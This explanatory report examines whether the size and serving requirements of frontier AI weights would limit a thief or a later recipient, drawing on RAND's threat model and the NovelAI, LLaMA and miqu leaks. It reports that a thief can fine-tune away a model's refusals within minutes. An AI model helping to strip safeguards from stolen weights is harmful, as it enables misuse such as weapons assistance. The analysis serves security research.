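# Whether the Size and Custom Serving Needs of Frontier AI Weights Limit Their Use After a Theft

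## What a recipient of stolen weights gets and what running them requires

The weights of an AI model, also called its parameters, are the numbers it learned in training. The weights and the code that runs them make up the working model. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and other developers keep the weights of their most capable ("frontier") models on their own computers and sell access over the internet, so customers send text and receive text back without getting a copy of the model.

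Security researchers worry that someone will steal a frontier model's weights. RAND, an American research institute, warned in a 2024 study that this would give an attacker a "nearly unrestrained ability to abuse them". Sella Nevo, the study's first author, explained why in the 80,000 Hours interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*. A developer can monitor what customers do with a model only while it runs on the developer's machines, and a thief can train away the refusals built into it. This argument depends on the holder of the files being able to run them. Frontier models are very large, their designs are mostly secret, and their developers serve them from data centres full of specialised chips. This raises the question of how much use the files would be to a recipient, meaning anyone who gets stolen weights, or use of them, from the original thief.

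Most of the evidence comes from open-weight models, whose developers have published the weights for download. Such a release is a decent stand-in for a theft in that nobody can recall the weights once they are out, as the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes. But a thief may get only the weights, while an open-weight release includes more. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) counts a model as open-weight only if its developer supplies the complete weights, the tokenizer (which converts text into numbers), a full account of the design and enough code to run the model.

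### From a question to an answer

Suppose a user types "Which planet has the most moons?" into a chat window. The software that loads the weights and runs the model is called an inference engine. It first puts the question into a chat template, a fixed pattern of markers that separates the user's words from the model's. The tokenizer then splits the result into tokens (units of text, often a short word or part of one) and replaces each token with its number in a fixed vocabulary. The engine uses each token's number to look up a long list of numbers in the weights, and the rest of the processing is arithmetic.

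The lists pass through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention mixes in information from the other tokens so far, and further multiplications by the weights transform the result. The stack outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The engine picks one, usually with a little randomness, adds it to the text and runs the whole stack again to get the next. According to an explainer by Red Hat, a software company, a 500-token answer requires running the model 500 times.

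A language model answers in two phases, which strain the hardware differently. *Deep dive into Text Generation Inference with LLMs*, part of a Hugging Face course, calls them prefill and decode. During prefill, the engine processes the entire question at once, which takes a lot of calculation. During decode, it produces the answer token by token, and memory becomes the bottleneck. To avoid repeating work at every step, the engine keeps intermediate results for all earlier tokens in the KV cache, which takes up memory on top of the weights. The cache grows with the length of the conversation and the number of users.

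The architecture is the sequence of operations that uses the weights, including the number of layers and what happens in each. The checkpoint is the set of files that holds the weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models*, a guide to the company's software, describes the architecture as the model's skeleton. In Hugging Face's format, a configuration file lists details such as the number of layers, and a second file contains the code for the operations inside them. The software builds an empty model from these two files and fills it with the weights from the checkpoint. A checkpoint alone doesn't include the operations needed to run the model.

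*The Silent Hyperparameter* (Pape, Evertz and Schönherr, 2026) counted 200 inference engines in January 2026, 132 of them open-source. Some, such as vLLM, are built for data centres. Others are built for whatever machine the user owns. The best known of these is llama.cpp, which runs on ordinary processors, graphics cards and some other chips, according to *ProfInfer* (2026). But no engine supports every architecture. *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025) reports that a typical engine supports dozens of popular model series. To run an unsupported architecture, somebody has to write a port, which is the code that adds support for it to the engine.

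### Experts and bits

Two design choices strongly affect how hard a model is to run. One is how many of its weights each token passes through. In a conventional ("dense") model, each token passes through all of them. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few. For example, Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*, an open-weight model from China with 2.8 trillion parameters, selects 16 of its 896 experts for each token. Its active parameters, the weights it uses to produce one token, number 104 billion, a little under 4% of the total. That share is higher than the share of experts selected, which is under 2%, because every token also passes through parts of the model outside those experts, such as attention. The company's newer K3.1 Pro is a further-trained version of K3, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*.

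This design reduces computation but not storage. The next token may need a different 16 experts, so the engine has to keep all 896 available. Roughly, total parameters determine how much memory a recipient needs, and active parameters determine how much computation each token takes. A machine can therefore be fast enough to run a model at a tolerable speed but have far too little memory to hold it.

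The other choice is precision, the number of bits used to store each weight. Sixteen bits can distinguish 65,536 values, eight bits 256, and four bits only 16. Quantization stores weights with fewer bits by rounding them to a coarser scale. Going from 16 bits to 8 halves the size of the files and the memory they occupy, and going to 4 halves them again. The model usually runs faster too, because the engine has less data to move for every token, but it loses some quality. Better methods limit the loss by running sample text through the model to find the weights that matter most, and then protecting those.

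Some developers round the weights themselves. Moonshot AI, for example, trained K3 to work with four-bit weights from the fine-tuning stage onward. A recipient of such weights gets files that are already small, but the developer has already done the easiest shrinking.

### Four needs

To use stolen weights, a recipient needs the files, code that matches the architecture, enough memory to hold the model, and enough speed for the intended use.

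Getting a copy of stolen weights is easier than running them. Copies cost little and spread without anyone's permission, as happened when Meta's LLaMA leaked in 2023. The NTIA, a US government agency, makes the same point about published models, citing one that the French company Mistral released over BitTorrent, a file-sharing network that no single party controls. But a complete set of files includes small items that are easy to overlook, such as the chat template. The tutorial *Understand open weights* warns that a wrong template can make good weights behave badly.

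The difficulty of getting code that matches the weights is harder to judge. *Model bring-up workflow*, part of the documentation from Modular, a firm that sells an inference platform, claims that most public checkpoints are close enough to a common design that supporting a new one takes only some renaming and a few changed settings. Others need new layers. This is encouraging for recipients, but it describes models that their developers intended outsiders to run. Nobody outside the closed labs can say how much their current architectures differ from the public ones.

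Code that runs the weights may still make the model perform worse. Pape and colleagues ran identical weights on five engines and a reference implementation, and benchmark scores differed by up to 16.6 percentage points. In the worst case, a small reasoning model scored 78.5% on a set of maths problems in the reference implementation and 61.9% in an engine called Ollama. The same model scored within 0.3 points of the reference in llama.cpp, SGLang and vLLM. Ollama is a front-end for llama.cpp, so the loss probably came from default settings rather than the arithmetic, and Pape and colleagues list correctable defaults among the causes. A recipient could catch an error this large by comparing results with the developer's published benchmark scores.

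A recipient without enough accelerator memory to hold a model can often still run it, but more slowly. An accelerator is a chip built for AI calculation, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU, and the memory attached to it is the fastest place for weights. When the model does not fit there, Hugging Face's software puts the remainder in the computer's main memory, and when that is full too, on disk. The software then has to fetch those weights from the slower store on every pass, which slows the model down.

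A recipient may therefore be able to meet some of these needs but not others. Someone with a few large hard drives and a copy of llama.cpp could have the files and the code for a model and still wait minutes for each word. A government with a giant cluster has more than enough memory and speed, but if the architecture is unfamiliar, it has to work out the code first. Size is the obstacle in the first case and secrecy in the second, and evidence about one is of little use in judging the other.

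The systems that customers use combine the model with hidden instructions, filters, web search and other tools, as Michaelov and colleagues describe. The weights include none of these additions. Lacking the filters won't hinder a criminal, but lacking the tools could, at least until the recipient attaches replacements.

### Who the recipients are

The term "attacker" is too broad to show who could use stolen weights. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) reviewed the safety policies of twelve AI developers and found undefined labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced", and some policies that described no actor at all. Zhang proposes describing an actor by six attributes: technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. RAND had earlier ranked attackers by their ability to steal weights, in five tiers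 from amateurs to the best state agencies. But a recipient doesn't need to be able to steal the weights. Using them depends mostly on hardware, engineering skill and patience, and five kinds of recipient are worth distinguishing on those grounds.

- A state with large AI data centres owns or can call on big clusters of accelerators, along with engineers who already run models on them.
- A state without large AI data centres may still have money, an intelligence service and good programmers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that countries lacking GPUs can download smaller versions of published models, sized for conventional servers. A stolen checkpoint comes in one size, unless the thief took the smaller models as well or somebody shrinks it.
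- A company can be anything from a start-up renting a few machines to a cloud provider with thousands. It has technical staff, and it also has an address, customers and bank accounts that a court can reach.
- An organised criminal group has money and a division of labour but no data centre, and good reason to avoid attention. In Zhang's scheme, groups with defined roles number about twelve to thirty people.
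- An individual works alone or with a couple of friends, on personal computers and whatever they can afford to rent. RAND's picture of a lone skilled attacker, which Zhang cites, has a few weeks and up to $10,000 to spend. Plenty of individuals would have less.

Running the model takes no rare skill if an engine already supports it. Running models on one's own machines and managing quantization is only the second of Zhang's five levels of technical sophistication. Writing a port for an undocumented architecture is a different kind of work that doesn't clearly fit any of those levels, but only one recipient has to do it. If a well-staffed group writes the port and lets it circulate, later recipients can use it without writing their own, and an individual at the end of the chain needs only the hardware.

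### Loading, answering, running agents

Running a stolen model can mean at least three things. The least demanding is loading it, so that the inference engine reads the files and produces sensible text, however slowly. The next is answering one user at a pace that a person can work with. The most demanding is running many agents at once. An agent is a model that works through a long task by itself, using tools such as a browser or a command line, and it can process a great many tokens without a human reading any of them.

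How many users a recipient can serve depends partly on software. Red Hat gives the example of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI that fits on a single 80-gigabyte accelerator. If the inference engine reserves memory for the longest conversation each user might have, the accelerator can serve 3 users. If the engine allocates memory only as conversations grow, the same accelerator can serve 50 or 60. *A Survey of LLM Inference Systems* (Pan and Li, 2025) describes such techniques, along with ways of grouping and scheduling requests, so they are public knowledge. But a recipient benefits from them only if the ported model works in an engine that has them. A bare script that runs the weights on an accelerator is adequate for one user but handles many users poorly.

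How much a slow machine limits the misuse of stolen weights depends on the kind of harm. Someone who wants help with one difficult problem can leave it running overnight, but it would be too slow for a gang that wants to probe thousands of company networks in a week.

The size of stolen weights could delay recipients, exclude some of them, or do neither. It delays them if they can all eventually use the model but must first spend weeks or months on code or hardware. How much that delay matters depends on how quickly the model becomes outdated, and when asked about this in an interview, Nevo said it depends on what the attacker wants the model for. Size excludes a recipient that cannot afford what a given outcome requires. It does neither if the machines and software recipients already have are good enough from the first day. The effect may differ between recipients and uses. Size could prevent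 an individual from running a hundred agents, still let the same person get one slow answer, and barely hinder a state with large data centres.

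## What security analysts expect recipients to be able to do

RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*, is about 150 pages long and mostly covers how an attacker could steal the weights and how a developer could prevent it. It devotes only a few sentences, near the start, to the case that the attacker could then use them. RAND calls unrestricted abuse "eminently feasible" for anyone who has the weights and names only two prerequisites, the computing power to run the model and knowledge of its architecture. RAND says the computing power costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens. It thinks the architecture is harder to protect than the weights, because many employees need to know it and an engineer can memorize it. An attacker who can't get the architecture from an employee might infer it from the structure of the weights.

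RAND treats the size of frontier models, which it puts at terabytes, as an obstacle to stealing them. Miles Brundage, in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, likewise argues that files this large are easier to keep inside a data centre, because its operators can limit how fast data leaves and hardly anyone needs direct access to the weights. Those limits don't affect a recipient who gets the files from the thief.

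Nevo was blunter in the 80,000 Hours interview, calling the computing cost "negligible" and the other requirements, including the architecture and some machine-learning skill, "fairly small potatoes". But Nevo was comparing them with the cost of training a model from scratch, which was an estimated $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A $300,000 server is also cheap by that comparison, but most individuals couldn't afford one. Nevo was a little less confident than the study about the architecture, saying that an attacker can't always fully infer it from the weights.

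The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, went further in 2026 and stated that stolen weights need no additional engineering. This is true only if the thief also took the developer's code or an existing inference engine already supports the model's architecture. Otherwise, someone has to write code to run the model.

The analysts cite no attempt to run a stolen frontier model in support of these judgements. RAND interviewed 32 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, but it used the interviews mainly for its recommendations and for estimating which attackers could carry out which kinds of theft. It gives no source for the half-cent figure. The claims about use are therefore informed assumptions, and they are much more likely to hold for the thief than for anyone the thief passes the weights to. As Nevo describes RAND's tiers, a large cybercrime group might spend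 up to $1 million on an operation, a capable state up to $10 million, and a leading state up to $1 billion if the operation is a top priority. An attacker that can spend $10 million on a break-in can also rent servers and hire engineers. But the groups Nevo expects to do harm with a model include terrorist organisations and anarchist hacker groups, which would presumably be more likely to receive frontier weights than to steal them, and RAND's reasoning applies less well to them.

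### What half a cent buys

RAND's price works out to $5 per million tokens. At that rate, the $10,000 budget RAND assumes for a lone skilled attacker would buy two billion tokens, or about 1.5 billion words. (The study also converts the price to $0.0065 per word, which must be an error for $0.0065 per thousand words.)

A lone attacker probably wouldn't get that rate, because it appears to be the running cost of a busy data centre. A data centre can serve many users each time its hardware fetches the weights from memory, whereas a single user has to pay for the whole machine. If fifty people would normally share it, the price per token for one person could be up to fifty times higher, or 25 cents per thousand tokens. That is still cheap for a handful of long answers. The bigger difficulty is getting a machine that can hold the model, which the price per token doesn't reflect.

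The estimate is also dated, because RAND published it a few months before OpenAI announced o1, a model that does better on hard problems when it uses more computation. Toby Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that a user of such a model might spend 1,000 times more on a difficult maths problem than on a simple question. Suppose the simple question takes 500 tokens. The hard problem then takes half a million, which cost $2.50 at RAND's data-centre price and $125 at fifty times that price. Either sum would deter few people. But ten thousand such problems would cost $25,000 even at RAND's price, which is not negligible for an individual or a small group.

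### Competing with the developer

Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further, arguing that the trend makes weights somewhat less worth stealing. In Ord's scenario, training computation stays at roughly the level of GPT-5, while the computation spent on each task after release grows a hundredfold. Running the model at scale then becomes the main expense, and a thief has to pay it in full, just as the developer does. The same chips can also run only a hundredth as many copies. This would seriously limit what a stolen model could do for the economy or army of a state with few accelerators.

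The size of this effect depends on where developers use the extra computation. They can also use it during training, by letting a model work on problems at great length and then training a model on the results. Some of the improvement then ends up in the weights, so a thief gets it without having to repeat that computation. Ord considers both uses and finds the consequences of heavier use during training harder to predict. In the abstract of the February version, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord predicted that rapid growth in computation after release would lower the importance of securing weights, but by October had softened this to "somewhat lower".

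Dave Banerjee similarly argues in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a state such as Russia couldn't make money by selling public access to a stolen model, because it currently lacks the GPUs and economies of scale to match OpenAI on price. Even if the stolen model were unreleased, Banerjee expects its developer to release its best model and undercut the thief.

Selling the files looks only a little better. Other countries might pay $100 million or more for frontier weights, but Banerjee doubts that they are worth that much. The buyers would have the same trouble competing on price. If open-weight models are only a couple of months behind, the stolen model also offers little beyond what anyone can download.

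This is plausible, but the post gives no figures for Russia's chips or anyone's costs, and Banerjee describes it as hastily written. It is also an argument about profit, and a government doesn't need to beat OpenAI's prices to run a model for its own intelligence service. Banerjee accepts this, and lists mass surveillance, bioterrorism and weapons development among the uses still open to a thief who has trained away the safeguards.

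The other use that Banerjee takes seriously is AI research. A lagging country could steal an unreleased model that makes its developer's researchers five times faster, and speed up its own work by as much. This argument seems to leave out Banerjee's own point about GPUs. Such research would require a great many agents running at once, plus chips for the experiments they propose, so a country too short of hardware to sell access would probably get less than the fivefold gain. A country with large AI data centres might get most of it.

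### Harms that need only a few answers

Running costs do much less to stop someone who wants only a few very good answers. Ord makes an exception for this case and gives the example of information needed to obtain chemical or biological weapons. If a model gives better answers when it spends longer on a problem, more models become good enough to help, and the person asking doesn't have to pay to serve millions of other users.

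Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) describes this sort of user. The company is mainly concerned about people with a basic scientific education who want help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and it expects them to need "dozens of queries" over weeks or months. That is a tiny workload for a model. A machine that took all night to produce each answer could produce sixty in two months, though the delay would make it very hard to hold a conversation.

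Anthropic considers two ways theft could help such a person. They might steal the weights, or somebody else might steal them, remove the safeguards and make the result widely available. Anthropic judges both unlikely because the theft would be difficult and because it expects to find out about a widely available copy and act to shut it down. It doesn't list a lack of suitable hardware among its reasons. The published report is redacted, so the internal version may discuss hardware, but Anthropic could easily have offered this reassurance in public if it believed it. Shutting down a copy is more realistic when a website sells access to it than when people share the files over BitTorrent.

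Nevo's point that a thief can train away a model's refusals is better supported than most claims about how stolen weights could be used. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that a few dozen training examples can undo even methods designed to resist tampering within minutes. However, training a model usually takes more memory than running it, so a thief would need a large enough machine to do this that quickly.

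*Small models, big threats* (2026) comes closest to measuring how much computation misuse takes. It simulates campaigns such as disinformation botnets, sexual extortion and voice-cloning fraud, and finds that nearly all of them could run on consumer hardware with small open-weight models. A fraudster who can clone voices with a free model on a home computer doesn't need a stolen one, so these findings are a poor reason to worry about stolen weights in particular. A stolen frontier model matters for tasks that small models can't do, and simulations of small models can't show what those tasks would require.

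### Chips and rival states

Governments have mostly approached the question through published weights, which they worry a rival state could use to get around limits on its hardware. In its 2024 report, NTIA warned that "countries of concern" might use open weights to avoid American restrictions on their computing power, because they could have similarly capable models without the same investment in chips. But NTIA also expected open weights to change little at the leading edge of the industry, partly because so few organisations have the computing power. Meta expected to own 350,000 of Nvidia's H100 accelerators by the end of that year, while leading universities had hundreds.

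These two judgements are compatible, because a recipient of published weights doesn't have to train the model but still has to run it. NTIA said in a footnote that the total computation saved depends on how heavily the recipient uses the model. It also observed that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres. It made this observation while considering whether legal measures such as takedown requests could limit the spread of weights. A data centre has an owner who can receive such a request. NTIA did not say that size would stop anyone from using a model. Its observation is most relevant to companies and to criminals who rent their hardware, and least relevant to a state that owns its data centres.

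Anthropic addressed the same subject in July 2026, during a debate over whether the United States should ban Chinese open-weight models. The company opposed a ban and wrote that harmless open-weight models cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them". It prefers to keep authoritarian governments from overtaking the United States by denying them powerful chips, because it believes China can't build better models than American ones without American hardware. That belief is about building models, and a government that stole one would skip the step that chip controls are meant to block. Its shortage of chips would then limit only how heavily it could use the model.

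AISI is more concerned with attackers in general. In July 2026, it warned that publishing the weights of a model with dangerous capabilities creates a "persistent and irreversible risk of misuse". AISI sees some value in the time open-weight models take to catch up with closed ones, because defenders with access to the best closed models can use it to prepare. It has considered this more pressing since April 2026, when two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability it had observed. If someone stole such a model, defenders would lose that time against every attacker able to run it, possibly without knowing it.

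## What happened after earlier model leaks

Three earlier leaks partly test the analysts' assumption that recipients can run the models they obtain. In October 2022, intruders took image models from NovelAI, a small company. In the other two cases, someone with authorised access passed on a language model. Meta's LLaMA leaked in March 2023, and a Mistral model appeared under the name "miqu" in January 2024.

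### NovelAI, October 2022

NovelAI sells a service that generates stories and images from text. The stolen image models are modified versions of Stable Diffusion, which Stability AI had published two months before the theft. A Japanese-language complaint about the stolen models, posted by the Hugging Face user stopleakedmodel (2023), dates the break-in to 6 October. NovelAI said at the time that some of its software and source code had also leaked, according to novelai.dev's *新闻* ("News"), a log kept by Chinese hobbyists.

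Memory was never much of an obstacle. Stable Diffusion has roughly a billion parameters, so a model built on it takes about 2 GB at 16 bits per weight, or 4 GB at 32. Many hobbyists were already running the original on gaming graphics cards, using a free program called Stable Diffusion web UI. The leaked weights loaded in that program, but the pictures didn't match those from the paid service, because NovelAI had changed more than the weights. Volunteers set out to copy the changes, and the compiler of *NovelAI Tutorial* (2022), aiamiauthor, kept a dated record. Together with the Chinese log, it gives this sequence:

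- 8 October: volunteers compared three versions of one picture. The first came from the leaked weights alone and the third from NovelAI itself. For the second, they had added the leaked decoder, which turns the model's internal numbers into a visible image, and edited the program's code by hand.
- 9 October: the hand edits had become unnecessary. The volunteers marked NovelAI's "Full" model as working and its "Curated" model as only partly matched.
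- 10 October: after an update that saved memory, the program ran quickly on a graphics card with only 4 GB.
- 11 October: a new option for the random noise that each picture starts from brought the results closer to the official service.
- 9 November: somebody had worked out two features of NovelAI's website, "Enhance" and "Variations". Both turned out to be simple combinations of steps that the free program already offered.

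The tutorial lists the noise option under 9 October, but one of its test prompts is from the 10th, so the author evidently kept editing that entry. A close copy of one model seems to have taken three to five days, while the other still had unexplained differences.

NovelAI's modifications to Stable Diffusion were small. Stable Diffusion passes the user's description through a text encoder and uses the output of the encoder's last layer. NovelAI's models use the layer before that, according to a NovelAI technical post, and the free program could imitate this with one setting. NovelAI also used hypernetworks, small add-on networks that adjust the numbers passing through the main model. The free program's developer, AUTOMATIC, added support for them in 55 lines of code (*added support for hypernetworks*). The core of that code multiplies its input by two sets of weights in turn and adds the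 result back to the input.

This is weak evidence that outsiders can work out a secret design, because the source code had leaked as well. Emad Mostaque, Stability AI's founder, accused the developer AUTOMATIC of using stolen code. According to novelai.dev, AUTOMATIC replied that the disputed function had been public since December 2021 and that NovelAI was the one borrowing code. AUTOMATIC was banned from the Stable Diffusion community's chat server anyway. Whoever was right, nobody had to deduce an unknown design from the weights alone, because the key code was either in the stolen files or already on the internet.

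The volunteers could also compare their copy with NovelAI's own service. They could give both the same description and random seed and see at once whether a change had helped. Recipients of a stolen frontier model could make similar but less exact comparisons if the model was already on sale, but not if its developer had never released it.

By 19 October many download links had stopped working, and the Chinese log included a request for readers to host copies, but the models stayed in circulation. In May 2023 stopleakedmodel posted the complaint on the page of endlessMix, a community anime model, which suggests that the poster thought endlessMix contained some of the stolen weights.

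### LLaMA, February and March 2023

Meta released LLaMA on 24 February 2023 in four sizes, with 7, 13, 30 and 65 billion parameters. It published the code to run the models and a paper about them, but sent the weights only to researchers whose applications it approved. On 3 March somebody posted the weights on the 4chan forum as a BitTorrent download, as Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* reported. The programmer Simon Willison's notes, *Running LLaMA 7B and 13B on a 64GB M2 MacBook Pro*, give the download size as 240 GB for all four models. The download included the tokenizer and the settings for each model, so recipients needed only Meta's public code and suitable hardware to run them.

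Meta had little chance of containing the files. A developer with the username shawwn (2023) described the first days in an interview for the technology news site *The Verge* on 6 March. The torrent download would have taken more than 16 hours, but among the partly downloaded files shawwn found the personal download link that Meta had sent to the leaker. The link still worked and delivered the models in about half an hour. Meta shut it off within two hours of shawwn publicising it. About 90 minutes after deciding to respond, shawwn had put a full copy on a storage service that charges nothing for downloads.

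Outsiders were running the leaked LLaMA weights by 4 March, a day after the leak. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) quotes a user who had loaded the smallest version that day in about 22 GB of graphics memory. The best gaming cards then had 24 GB, so the smallest version could run on consumer hardware, but only with a very expensive card.

For several days, though, the consensus on Twitter was that LLaMA was bad. shawwn blamed the default settings in Meta's code, which, among other problems, did not penalize repetition. With better settings, shawwn judged its output close to GPT-3's. shawwn was experienced and found the fault in an evening or so, but a less experienced recipient might well have concluded that the weights were no good. Pape and colleagues later measured the same kind of fault across inference engines.

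### The first days of llama.cpp

On 10 March, a week after the torrent appeared, the Bulgarian programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp. The project's first description, *llama.cpp* (2023), gives its main goal as running LLaMA on a MacBook. At the time, most AI software relied on large libraries and ran best on Nvidia accelerators. Gerganov wrote the whole calculation in plain C and C++, with no other libraries to install, and ran it on the computer's ordinary processor. That let the model use the computer's main memory, which is usually larger than a graphics card's and much cheaper to expand.

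The program also quantized the weights from 16 bits to 4. This shrank the files to a little under a third of their original size, rather than a quarter, because the format also stores a scaling number for each small group of weights.

| LLaMA version | Weights at 16 bits | Weights after 4-bit quantization |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 13 GB | 3.9 GB |
| 13 billion | 24 GB | 7.8 GB |
| 30 billion | 60 GB | 19.5 GB |
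| 65 billion | 120 GB | 38.5 GB |

The program loaded all of the weights into memory, so it needed slightly more memory than the size of the file. In Gerganov's first published run, the smallest version took about 4.5 GB, including half a gigabyte for the KV cache. The user on 4 March had needed 22 GB of graphics memory for the same model. The program also ran at about 18 tokens per second on an Apple computer, which was fast enough to be pleasant to use.

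The change was just as large for the biggest version. Its 120 GB of weights would have filled one and a half of the 80 GB accelerators then used in data centres. shawwn said on 6 March that a single accelerator, rented for about $2 an hour, could already run it, which implies that somebody had reduced the weights to about 8 bits each. At 4 bits, it no longer needed an accelerator. *llama.cpp* predicted that it would fit on a MacBook with 64 GB of memory, which is consistent with the size of the weights at 4 bits.

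Gerganov described the first release as "hacked in an evening" and warned that it might not work correctly. It supported only the smallest version of the model, and its output usually became incoherent after 30 or 40 tokens. Support for the other sizes came the next morning. On 12 March a contributor added a repetition penalty, one of the settings that shawwn had found missing from Meta's code.

A head start helped Gerganov finish the port in only an evening. *Large language models are having their Stable Diffusion moment* (Willison, 2023) notes that he had already written a similar program for Whisper, OpenAI's speech recognition model. Meta's code also specified every operation the new program had to reproduce.

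Willison had the smallest version running on a laptop the same night and the next size up by the following morning. He had expected to wait years before a model of that class could run on a personal computer. On 12 March somebody ran the smallest version on a Raspberry Pi, a hobbyist computer the size of a bank card, at 10 seconds per token. The next day it ran on a Google phone at 26 seconds per token. At those speeds, a 500-token answer takes about 83 minutes on the Raspberry Pi and more than three and a half hours on the phone. These demonstrations showed that the model could load on such devices, but hardly anyone would want to use it that slowly.

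LLaMA had not been trained to follow instructions and could only continue a text, so a user who wanted an explanation had to write the start of it and let the model finish. shawwn expected hobbyists to have something as smooth as ChatGPT on their own machines within a year or two. Within days of that prediction, a Stanford laboratory released Alpaca, a version of LLaMA that followed instructions but was much rougher than ChatGPT. By 18 March, the hosting company Replicate was marvelling in its weekly round-up, *Week 3 of LLaMA* (2023), at how much people had built.

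Justine (2023), a volunteer on llama.cpp, announced on 5 April that the program now loaded LLaMA 100 times faster and with half the memory, because it read the weights straight from the file instead of making its own copy. In June, members of a US Senate subcommittee wrote to Mark Zuckerberg about the leak (US Senate, 2023). They were worried about spam, fraud and malware, and asked how Meta had assessed the risk.

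The leak was only partly responsible for this work. Justine mentions that many people who struggled to run LLaMA at home had signed up for it through Meta. Some of it would probably have happened without the torrent, but with fewer people testing it.

### miqu, January 2024

In late January 2024 an anonymous user posted a 70-billion-parameter language model called miqu, and word of it spread through 4chan. Some people suspected that Mistral had leaked it on purpose. VentureBeat noted that the French company often released models without an announcement. On 31 January its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed that the model was Mistral's and blamed "an over-enthusiastic employee of one of our early access customers" (TechBriefly, 2024). Mensch called it an old model, which Mistral had retrained from Meta's Llama 2 to start work quickly with a few customers. The leaked copy was quantized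 and carried a watermark.

Only the quantized files of miqu leaked, but this did little to limit their use. At 16 bits, 70 billion weights take 140 GB, and most hobbyists who got such a file would have quantized it first anyway. Judging by LLaMA's largest version, a 4-bit copy would be a little over 40 GB, small enough for a well-equipped home computer. The files were in the format that llama.cpp reads, and nobody had to write a port because Llama 2's design was public and llama.cpp already supported it. People had needed a week to get LLaMA running on laptops, whereas miqu could run on a suitable laptop as soon as the download finished.

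By 1 February, The Decoder had reported that miqu matched or beat Mixtral, Mistral's best open-weight model, in most tests run by enthusiasts. In one benchmark it ranked second, behind GPT-4. The tests were informal, but they show that the compressed copy was still a strong model.

Quantized weights are inconvenient to train further because ordinary training software expects 16-bit numbers. Somebody solved this by converting the files back. Each short code stands for a particular value, so a program can write that value out in 16 bits. This doesn't restore the lost precision, but the training software accepts the result. *Senku 70B Full GGUF* describes a fine-tuned version of such a copy and reports a score of 84.89 on EQ-Bench, a test of emotional understanding. *miqu 1 103b GGUF* describes a version enlarged to 103 billion parameters by interleaving the model's layers with copies of themselves.

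The watermark may have helped Mistral find out which customer the copy came from. It did nothing to stop people using it.

### How far this carries over to frontier models

These leaked models were all far smaller than current frontier models. Closed developers don't publish parameter counts, but the open-weight Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which is 40 times as many as miqu, 400 times as many as the smallest LLaMA and nearly 3,000 times as many as NovelAI's models.

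Size would slow the spread of the files but not stop it. At 4 bits per weight, K3's weights take up about 1.4 TB, which would take about four days to download at the speed of shawwn's torrent.

The difference matters far more for running the model. LLaMA moved from data-centre hardware to laptops because users could compress its weights from 16 bits each to four. Moonshot AI has already compressed K3's weights to four bits. To fit K3 on the 64 GB MacBook that could hold the largest LLaMA, a recipient would have to store each weight in less than a fifth of a bit. A thief could compress stolen weights further if the developer still kept them at 16 bits, but not nearly enough to run the model on a laptop.

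Hobbyists' enthusiasm for LLaMA may not carry over to a stolen frontier model either. Willison observed that none of the dozens of large language models released before LLaMA had caught on in the same way, because they were too weak, too hard to run at home or too restricted to tinker with. Even someone who had obtained a copy of GPT-3 would have needed several accelerators, at $8,000 or more each, to run it. Thousands of people worked on LLaMA because they could try it right away on a machine they owned. A stolen model that needed a rack of servers would attract fewer volunteers, though they might be better funded.

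All three cases provide even less evidence about secret architectures, because no recipient had to work with a checkpoint that had both an unfamiliar design and no code. LLaMA came with Meta's code, miqu had a public design, and NovelAI had modified a public model, and its source code leaked along with the weights.

People who receive leaked weights today have better software for running them than people had when LLaMA leaked. Gerganov had to write llama.cpp before LLaMA could run on a laptop, but it was already available to the people who downloaded miqu ten months later. The project has kept growing, and when the company behind it joined Hugging Face, Willison wrote that its effect on running models at home was hard to overstate. A thief's customers would start with that software and with many people who know how to extend it.

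The public record is also skewed toward hobbyists' successes. Hobbyists post their progress within hours, which is why anyone can date these events to the day. A criminal group or an intelligence service that got a model running would have good reason to keep quiet, and leaks that nobody managed to use have probably left no trace.

There is no publicly documented theft or leak of a large closed model's weights from 2025 or 2026. Two similar-sounding incidents at Anthropic did not involve the theft or leak of weights. In March 2026 the company accidentally published about 500,000 lines of source code for Claude Code, its programming agent, according to the OECD's *Anthropic Faces AI Model Theft by Chinese Firms and Major Source Code* (2026). The "theft" in that title refers to Anthropic's accusation that Chinese firms had used networks of accounts to extract Claude's abilities through its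 answers. Claude Code runs on the customer's computer and sends requests to the model, so its source code wouldn't help anyone run stolen weights, though it could supply some of the tools that weights alone don't include.

A month later, outsiders reportedly gained access to Claude Mythos, a model that Anthropic had considered too dangerous to release, by guessing its online location (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos by reportedly guessing*). People who gain access this way use the model on the hardware that already serves it, so they don't have to port it to other hardware or supply their own memory. They lose access as soon as somebody closes the gap.

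## Calculating the storage, memory and speed a trillion-parameter model needs

Anyone can calculate what the largest open-weight models need, because their developers publish the parameter counts and the precision of the weights. Kimi K3 has 2.78 trillion parameters, 104 billion of them active. Willison's *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* (2026) gives the size of its checkpoint as 1.56 TB. *Deploy Kimi K3 on GPU Cloud* (2026), a guide from the accelerator rental firm Spheron, gives the same size for K3.1 Pro's checkpoint. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro, another Chinese model, has 1.6 trillion parameters, 49 billion of them active.

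The size of a checkpoint follows from a simple formula:

file size in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

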